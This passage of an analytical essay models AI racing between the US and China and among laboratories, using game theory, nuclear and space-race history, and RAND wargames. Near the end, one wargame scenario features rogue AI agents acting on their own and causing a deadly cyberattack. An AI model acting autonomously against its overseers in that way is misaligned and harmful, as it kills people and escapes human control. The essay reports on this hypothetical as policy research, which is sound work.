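Other parts of the same government can push for safety. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review in The American Scholar of a history of nuclear accidents, credits engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, with designing devices that make accidental detonation less likely. The engineers persuaded the Pentagon to install the devices, often against the wishes of Air Force officials who feared their weapons would be less ready for use. The engineers had a different job from the Air Force and enough access to senior officials to overcome its objections.

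The evidence for these theories has limits. Sagan uses formerly classified archives to document frightening near misses, but none of them led to nuclear war, so he and Waltz can draw opposite lessons from the same record. Allison presented his accounts of the missile crisis mainly to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that his models needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision* still did not explain the crisis.

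### Who can start and who can stop

Allison also treated policy as the product of bargaining between officials with different responsibilities, who may end up with a policy that none of them wanted. When the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought an attack was feasible and recommended considering nuclear weapons for it. State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious even with a bomb. Civilian leaders rejected the attack after the Soviet Union refused to cooperate. A model with a single American player would leave out this disagreement, even though a different balance of power in Washington might have led to war.

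Senior American officers continued to advocate preventive war against the Soviet Union after Presidents Truman and Eisenhower had ruled it out. Sagan suggests that officers tend to see war as inevitable, prefer to attack first, and leave the political consequences to others. Waltz doubts that officers are keener than civilians to use force in a crisis, and Sagan accepts that Waltz may be right about military interventions in general. If Sagan is right about preventive war, a state that expects to lose an AI race is more likely to attack when its armed forces dominate the decision.

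Dividing power can make a state either more or less cautious, depending on who has to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that three agencies each have an independent 30 per cent chance of favouring the deployment of a doubtful AI system:

| Who decides | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|
| One agency alone | 30% |
| Any of the three can deploy it | 66% |
| All three must agree | 3% |

In practice the differences would be smaller, because agencies that share information tend to reach similar conclusions. But a service or regulator that can block a deployment still makes the state more cautious than a single decision-maker would be.

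The same veto can prevent a state from slowing down. If all three agencies must agree to withdraw a system already in use, and each has a 70 per cent chance of favouring withdrawal, the chance of withdrawal is only 34 per cent. Vetoes protect existing policy, so they make a state less likely to deploy a dangerous system but can also keep that system in use longer once it is deployed.

### Leaders who share unequally in gains and costs

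Even if every organisation obeyed its orders, the leader who gave them might not want what was best for the country. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, study leaders who receive some share of the gains from a war and bear some share of the costs. A leader's bias, *B*, is the share of the gains divided by the share of the costs, so a leader who gets 3 per cent of the gains and bears 2 per cent of the costs has a bias of 1.5. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against costs just as the country would.

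In their model, a leader wants war if

*BpGw*ᵣ > [*C* + (1 − *p*)*G*]*w*,

where *p* is the country's chance of winning, *w* is its wealth and *w*ᵣ is its rival's. War destroys a fraction *C* of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. Suppose each country has a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.4. A country can then expect to gain 20 from conquest and lose 30 from destruction and defeat, so only a leader with a bias above 1.5 would attack.

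The same ratio fits into Abraham and colleagues' racing condition. In the earlier example, a country that accelerated improved its expected share of the prize by 1.6 points. If the shared cost of catastrophe is 2, an unbiased leader who trusts the rival holds back. A leader with a bias of 1.5 values the gain at 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, which is more than 2, and races. The table shows how bias changes the trust that restraint requires:

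| Leader's bias | Weighted gain from racing | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1.25 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | Races in any case |

In this game, one biased leader is enough to make both countries race, just as one unworried government was. Suspected bias can have the same effect, because an unbiased leader needs to be 80 per cent confident that the rival will hold back. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival's leader has a bias of 1.5, that confidence can be at most 75 per cent, which rules out cooperation.

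A given bias matters less when the disaster is larger. If the shared loss were 16, a leader would need a bias above 10 to race against a rival known to be holding back. This supports the argument that the unitary-actor assumption works better when the stakes are high, provided leaders expect to share the loss.

Leaders may not take full account of harm that would happen after they left office. A president who enjoyed all the prestige of an early lead but ignored half of the expected harm, because it would fall in a successor's term, would have a bias of 2. Timing can also encourage caution. If most of the benefits of AI would arrive under a successor but an accident could happen at any time, the current leader's bias might be below 1.

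Jackson and Morelli note that fear of losing office after a defeat can also lower a leader's bias towards war. There is some evidence that politicians are influenced by what they personally stand to lose. *No Kin In The Game* found that members of the US Congress with draft-age sons were less likely to vote for conscription than those with draft-age daughters.

### Why a country might want a biased leader

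Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders never go to war if their countries can pay each other to keep the peace and treaties are enforceable. But under these conditions a country may gain from having an aggressive leader. In their example, a leader with a bias of 3 demands 10 points to stay at peace, and an unbiased rival is just willing to pay. If both countries choose leaders with a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war, and each country loses 10 points on average.

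The strategy is also risky if circumstances might change. If the winner would take 60 per cent of the loser's wealth instead of 40, the aggressive leader would demand almost 17 points. The rival would still pay no more than 10, so they would fight. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. It finds that a country that can choose its leader always selects one biased towards war, and that war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay.

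In talks about pacing AI, a government that seemed eager to race might likewise get better terms, such as access to chips. However, the result on leaders assumes enforceable agreements, which rival states largely lack. Abraham and colleagues' game has no payments, and a visibly cautious leader is more useful there because the rival can be more confident that the leader will hold back.

### Gambling to stay in office

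A leader who expects to be removed after a defeat has little to lose from a desperate gamble. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applies this idea to foreign interventions, where the head of government usually knows much more than the public. Voters who cannot judge the decision have to judge the result, so a leader facing defeat may keep fighting in the hope of a late victory.

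The same could happen in an AI race. Suppose a country is certain to lose if it keeps its precautions. If it abandons them, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 50 per cent chance of losing anyway and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Victory is worth 5 to the country, defeat −2 and a disaster −20. The leader cares only about staying in office, which victory guarantees and both defeat and disaster prevent:

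| Choice | Country's expected payoff | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the precautions | −2 | 0% |
| Abandon them | −3.5 | 30% |

The leader gambles even though the country would do better to accept defeat. A disaster ten times as bad would lower the country's expected payoff from gambling to −39.5, but it would not change the leader's choice, because the leader would still lose nothing more than office. A disaster that threatened the leader's own life would deter the leader more.

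A leader who would certainly survive a defeat has the opposite incentive, because accepting defeat keeps them in office while gambling carries a 20 per cent chance of losing it. With these numbers, a leader gambles only if their chance of surviving a defeat is below 60 per cent. Fear of removal therefore makes leaders more careful when they are secure and more reckless when they are vulnerable.

Voters could weaken leaders' incentive to gamble by punishing them even when a gamble succeeds. But voters would have to know which precautions the government had skipped, and the government would probably keep that secret.

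## How does racing abroad affect the regulation of firms at home?

A government can order all its own companies to slow down at once, but nobody can do the same to rival states. A government that fears a foreign rival may still hesitate to regulate its companies, because it wants to control them but also wants them to stay ahead.

### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government must satisfy a foreign rival and domestic groups at once. A country's "win-set" is the set of deals that its domestic groups would ratify, and two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Ratification may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate, or it may just mean that the companies and agencies that have to carry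 out a deal are willing to.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead of China in AI, and the two negotiate over how much of that lead will remain after a joint slowdown. China would accept any deal that left the United States no more than four months ahead. The possible deals then depend on Congress:

| Smallest lead Congress would accept | Deals both sides would ratify | Halfway point |
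|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 months | 3.5 to 4 months | 3.75 months |
| 5 months | None | No deal |

In the second row, a stubborn Congress gets American negotiators better terms, because they can truthfully say that Congress would reject a smaller lead. In the third row, the same stubbornness makes a deal impossible. Each side also has reason to exaggerate how stubborn its domestic groups are, so governments can miss a deal that both countries would have ratified.

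A government may also sign a deal in good faith and then fail to deliver it, as President Wilson did when the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Putnam called this involuntary defection.

Bargaining with other states can also make new policies possible at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Putnam's main example, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Each measure already had supporters inside the government that adopted it, but those supporters prevailed only once the measure was part of an international deal. A president who wanted to limit AI research might use an agreement with China in the same way. Companies that would fight a limit on themselves alone might accept one that also applied to their Chinese competitors.

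Voters might accept a slower pace than the companies would. In a February 2026 Pew survey, cited in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Those answers do not show how many would still want a slowdown if they thought it would benefit China.

### The race inside the race

Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that two barely controlled AI races are under way, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the more radical view that the race to AGI is in practice mainly between American companies. If so, the US government could remove much of the pressure to rush by regulating those companies, without any agreement with China.

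Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much difference this could make. The model has three laboratories in one country. Each spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety research and chooses once how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. As in Gan's model of two countries, the danger lasts until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value, and each month of lead over a rival raises a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by about 8 per cent.

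Suppose that a month's delay by all *N* laboratories would lower the cumulative hazard by *V*. A laboratory that delays alone lowers it by only *V*/*N*. It also gives up *r*, the monthly discount rate, and some of its chance of winning, which together cost it *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* as a proportion of its expected payoff. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a head start matters. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if

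*V* > *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule, nobody's odds change and all of the hazard counts, so the delay is worthwhile if *V* is greater than *r*. In Gan's main example, *V* has to exceed 0.083 for a laboratory acting alone, but only 0.0025 under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff. The results are:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
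|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from ending the contest for the prize depends on the order in which Gan makes the changes. If the contest ends first, the risk falls by 63 points, or 91 per cent of the total reduction. If each laboratory first has to count all of the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and ending the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 per cent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. They differ so much because the contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm it adds gives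 three times as much relative weight to the prize.

These shares depend on the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures for timing and risk, and on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories would use half of their computing power for capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap on average, less than the laboratories' neglect of each other's losses does. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, the laboratories would exceed the assumed speed even without a contest, so no strength of competition fits it.

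One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, but the laboratories in his model choose a speed once and cannot react later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and adjust, and they can keep to a slower pace without a binding rule if the hazard is high enough.

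A foreign rival limits how long a government can delay its own firms. The ideal common rule delays completion by 51 months, but in Gan's model of two countries, a laggard needs only 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If the government allows no more than 12 months of delay, the best common rule removes 28 of the 69 percentage points of risk. That figure doesn't include the danger from the rival's own programme.

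Open publication has a similar drawback. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But foreign laboratories, which Gan's model leaves out, could read the findings too.

### Fewer laboratories or cheaper computing power

A government could change the number of competing laboratories instead of limiting their speed directly. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 to 53 per cent if only two laboratories race, and rises to 81 per cent if four do.

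*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, finds that having more firms makes the race more dangerous. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make the race safer in a small market but more dangerous in a large one, where firms race even though they expect a loss. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

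Governments can also influence the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ, with *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β,

where *X*ₛ is the computing power it uses for safety, *X*ₚ is what it uses for performance, and *p* is the resulting performance. A high θ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe, and the other letters are constants.

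Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half, the odds rise by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29 per cent when θ is 2. Cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make one more likely. Helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rival often lowers safety, since the rival cuts precautions to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many sets of parameter values but did not prove them. They also assume that developers value performance only as a way to win.

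A heavily subsidised national champion could keep a government both ahead and safe only if the subsidy put foreign developers out of contention as well as domestic competitors. A rival government could respond by subsidising its own developers.

### How companies use the rival

Companies have an interest in telling their government that regulation would help a rival state. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

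In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta made a similar argument against state laws in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data. At a Senate hearing that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Senators from both parties also spoke of beating China.

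These examples show that companies use the argument, but not how often it decides the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used.

Rivalry with China can also be an argument for regulation. Anthropic has cited the Chinese threat in calling for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that treating AI as a matter of national security encourages the government to review and license American AI. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms themselves may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

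Transformer also disputes that China is racing to AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, and the government has not concentrated the country's computing power in a single project.

The rivalry can be real even if China has no such project. In 2017, China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. A participant in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* said that some people on both sides see a race, though he doubted that it drives most American policy. According to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, American technology controls and China's responses are already causing each other to escalate.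 A RAND report describes how an early lead in AGI could become permanent if the leader kept reinvesting its gains, so even a mainly economic contest could have a lasting winner.

American politicians can have the same effect on negotiations whether they believe in the race or merely find it useful, because either raises the smallest lead that Congress would accept. American statements can also narrow the range of agreements that China would ratify. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai soon after the plan's release said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

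### What the current rules cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. According to Gan, they also agreed to meet regularly to work out common safety standards.

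The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety research. If all three laboratories in his model raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, but the risk would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent. The accord's text suggests that its steps might later become law, but a law that only made them compulsory would not limit speed either.

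China's rules for its own developers have a similar gap. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies must register their algorithms and complete a security assessment before they offer the public any generative AI service that could influence opinion. The measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

### Do rules at home weaken a state abroad?

Rules that slow a country's companies can reduce its lead, and in Gan's model of two countries, some limits raised the global risk. Rules against releasing a model may do little to slow a rival state. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get similar capabilities another way. A state may be able to steal the model or train its own on the model's outputs, while small organisations that need it to defend themselves cannot. In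 Commey's illustrative example, capable adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. Commey does not conclude that companies should release everything, because that would also help opportunistic criminals.

Some rules may slow firms only slightly. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that several measures would reduce risk without much effect on innovation. A government could adopt these whatever its rival did.

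Domestic rules can also make a state's promises more believable. Suppose a government sincerely agrees to a limit on AI research, but each of its three leading companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly breaking it. The chance that all three comply is only 73 per cent. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' game, with a shared cost of 2, a rival holds back only if it is at least 80 per cent confident of compliance, so at 73 per cent it races. If inspections cut each company's chance of cheating to 3 per cent, the chance that all three comply rises to 91 per cent, and the rival does better by holding back.

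A law is harder to reverse than a voluntary accord or an executive order. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and a foreign government has to consider what the next president might reverse.

A binding limit might even lead a rival to slow down without an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, this depends on the number of competitors. When laboratories are nearly level and one slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps even if it loses. With four laboratories, the prize must be more than eight times that value, but with two, any prize is enough. A player whose only rival has slowed down is already more likely to win, so it gains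 less from going faster. If states responded like these laboratories, restraint by one competitor would be more likely to slow the other in a race between the United States and China than to slow the rest in a larger group of AI companies.

None of this works unless the rival knows that the limit exists and that companies are obeying it. The White House accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so it gives Beijing little evidence of how fast they are moving. China's exemption for unreleased systems leaves Washington equally uncertain about Chinese developers.

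## Have states cut safety in past and present races?

The United States has misjudged a rival's secret programme before. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that an atomic bomb project was unlikely to succeed, but the leaders of the American project continued to fear a German bomb.

That race and several from the Cold War are a rough test of the models. A case supports them if precautions slowed a state down and it dropped them because of its rival. It also matters whether accidents caused harm at home or abroad.

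### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that won President Roosevelt's support for nuclear research. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that a badly run committee with little money then oversaw the work for about three years. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years, and thus began to race in earnest at about the time Germany gave up. Preston (2017) attributes the effort to uncertainty about German progress and fear of the worst case.

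Safety and speed conflicted most clearly over the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay the bomb for further calculations and tests. They attribute the decision to press on partly to uncertainty about Germany. The project's physicists calculated that such a disaster was improbable, though some still worried until the first test.

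The models fit less well with what happened when the error became known. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found German papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he would have "done nothing for the bomb". In most of the models, a state that learns it has no serious rival can take more care, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the news.

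Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the test's timing. The project had other reasons to hurry, because the war with Japan continued and President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a test before the meeting. The test took place on 16 July, during a spell of thunderstorms, although the project's weather forecaster had preferred other dates. Fallout drifted over ranches and villages in New Mexico whose residents had received no warning, and Congress did not extend compensation to them until 2025. Historians still dispute how much rivalry with the Soviet Union influenced American decisions that summer.

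### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of the danger when rivals know the race is close. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. A launch failed in December, and the United States put a satellite into orbit in January. This shows that rivalry made the Americans hurry, but the failed rocket carried no crew, so the crew deaths of 1967 are a better test of whether states cut safety.

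On 27 January 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee inside their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. But the cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA's review board suspected an electrical fault but could not confirm the source of the fire. It criticised the wiring, the amount of flammable material and the lack of provision for escape.

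Using pure oxygen in the Apollo 1 cabin involved a trade-off, because a system that mixed oxygen with nitrogen would have been heavier and more complicated. Whether the race caused the fire is less clear. The flight director Gene Kranz told his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule, which President Kennedy had set by promising a Moon landing before the end of the decade. A Senate committee put more emphasis on overconfidence, since NASA had used pure oxygen for years without a disaster.

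Three months later, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1. All three previous attempts to fly the new spacecraft without a crew had gone seriously wrong. The Americans had flown ten crewed missions in the past two years and the Soviets none, and Soviet leaders wanted a success. Komarov died on 24 April when the capsule's main parachute stayed in its container and the reserve tangled.

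The investigators concluded that the small parachute meant to pull out the main one had not pulled hard enough. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer on the programme, later suggested that a manufacturing mistake had left the inside of the parachute container rough and sticky. If he was right, a slower programme might have made the same mistake, though another uncrewed flight could have revealed it. One former KGB officer is the main source for the popular story that engineers listed 203 faults before the launch and that Yuri Gagarin tried to stop it, and some historians doubt his account.

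Both countries then stopped flying crews until October 1968. NASA redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin atmosphere on the launch pad, and it still reached the Moon first. Each accident had killed only the careless side's own crew, which gave each government a strong reason to improve. But the Soviet pause also meant that the American one did less to set NASA back in the race. In December 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon earlier than planned, partly because of intelligence that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts there first.

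Schedule pressure can arise without a foreign rival. The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger found such pressure at NASA long after the race to the Moon had ended.

### Bombers on airborne alert

From the early 1960s, the United States kept about a dozen B-52 bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Rivalry directly caused the risk of accidents with these bombers. Keeping them on the ground would have been safer, but it would have reduced readiness for war rather than speed of development.

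On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs exploded on impact and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. American personnel shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States, and the Navy took almost three months to recover the bomb that fell into the sea. Spain banned further flights over its territory with nuclear weapons.

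The alert continued elsewhere. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed ending it in 1966, since missiles had made the flights largely unnecessary and stopping them would save money. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides compromised on about four bombers a day. On 21 January 1968, foam cushions beside a heating vent caught fire in one of these bombers near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One of the seven crew members died, and the bomber crashed, spreading plutonium over the sea ice. The United States then stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine alert.

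Most of the harm fell on American airmen, clean-up workers and the territory of two friendly countries. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially prohibited nuclear weapons there, although documents released in 1995 showed that its prime minister had tacitly accepted them in 1957. The Soviet Union was unharmed, but it could have suffered too. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan argued that a nuclear explosion at Thule, in Greenland, might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, because the base there had an early-warning radar.

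The United States reduced the risk after the Palomares accident, but it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air only after the Thule accident. By then, stopping sacrificed little military capability because the country had missiles and bombers ready on the ground.

### Sharing safety and stopping alone

States have also helped rivals become safer. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. The speech gave away little of military value because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The United States was also safer if Soviet officers could not start a war on their own. It is hard to know how much difference the speech made, because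 Soviet leaders already controlled their warheads tightly by other means.

Some American officers thought that locks on nuclear weapons would slow a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the lock codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this in 2014.

Stopping alone had a worse result in biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that its biologists favoured performance over safety partly because they feared the Americans might catch up, though the Americans had stopped. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of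 the programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it. The government blamed contaminated meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The same mistake could have killed people in a careful programme too, but because of the secrecy, the accident didn't make anyone else more cautious.

### What a few accidents can show

These cases are well known largely because something went wrong, which limits what they can show about how often racing causes accidents. Suppose that rivalry doubles the yearly chance of a serious accident from 5 to 10 per cent. The chance of at least one accident in a decade then rises from 40 to 65 per cent. If we picked a racing decade at random and found an accident in it, that would be only modest evidence that racing adds danger, and it would be no evidence if we had picked the decade because it contained an accident.

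Individual cases are better at showing how states made their decisions. McNaughton's speech shows that a government can help a rival with safety during an arms race, and the Joint Chiefs' objections show that rivalry can keep a dangerous practice going after an accident. But every disaster here was small enough to survive, so these cases don't show what states do when a disaster could ruin both rivals. Ord compares the bomb's history to another traveller's journey "in a nearby land", useful for hints but not as a map. He notes that newer technologies such as AI are not in themselves weapons, and that companies may play a larger part in developing them.

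### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Americans discussing an AI race have openly invoked the Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to achieve AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* contrasts such statements with China's public conduct, which gives little sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. It also points out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has loosened its restrictions, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

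Rendall and his co-authors take much of this case from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people associated with the United States. They also cite contrary evidence, including an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reads Beijing's intentions very differently. It treats a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026 as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. By its own account of the speech, though, Xi cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. A country could pursue that aim by racing to superintelligence, but also by selling cheap AI widely and writing the rules for its use.

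The absence of public evidence is only moderately reassuring, because Soviet leaders hid a huge biological weapons programme for years. American leaders, on the other hand, feared a German bomb programme that hardly existed. Data centres for superintelligence would probably be harder to hide than a pathogen laboratory. But Rendall and his co-authors limit their claim to the present, and nobody outside China's government knows whether China would hold back if the United States slowed down.

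### Playing out a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of how American officials might react to signs of a Chinese race. In each, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a fictional crisis and recommend a response to the president. Girven, of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in the first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

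*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of the scenario closest to the models. Players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI already and asked for government support. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Believing that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also made players more aggressive. Acting on their advice would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

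The players disagreed about the payoffs, that is, how bad defeat and disaster would each be. Each group's recommendation made sense given its own view. This fits the models but does not show which view a real government would take.

Players agreed more when they faced a common danger. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four game sessions about a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Before players knew the source, they said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war but that a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. When they learned that AI agents were acting on their own, all four groups wanted to work with China and wished that a back channel had been prepared in advance. The disaster had happened by then, so cooperating no longer meant giving up a lead. The sessions therefore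 do not show that the same players would have slowed down to prevent it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scenario, which 119 participants worked through in ten sessions. They faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while several states and other groups tried to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

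RAND designed the exercises to prepare officials, not to predict what they will do. In the four sessions on the cyberattack, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. All of them played Americans, so no Chinese team could surprise them, reject an offer or cheat. In the moonshot scenario, RAND also told players that China was racing, which in reality is the point in dispute. RAND summarised themes from the discussions without counting how many players favoured each response.

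One board game gives players the roles of rival governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, players acting as companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players acting as governments sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying its AI when they thought they were falling behind. Both patterns resemble the models' predictions, but players face no real consequences for starting a war, and the game's rules assume that they are in a race.
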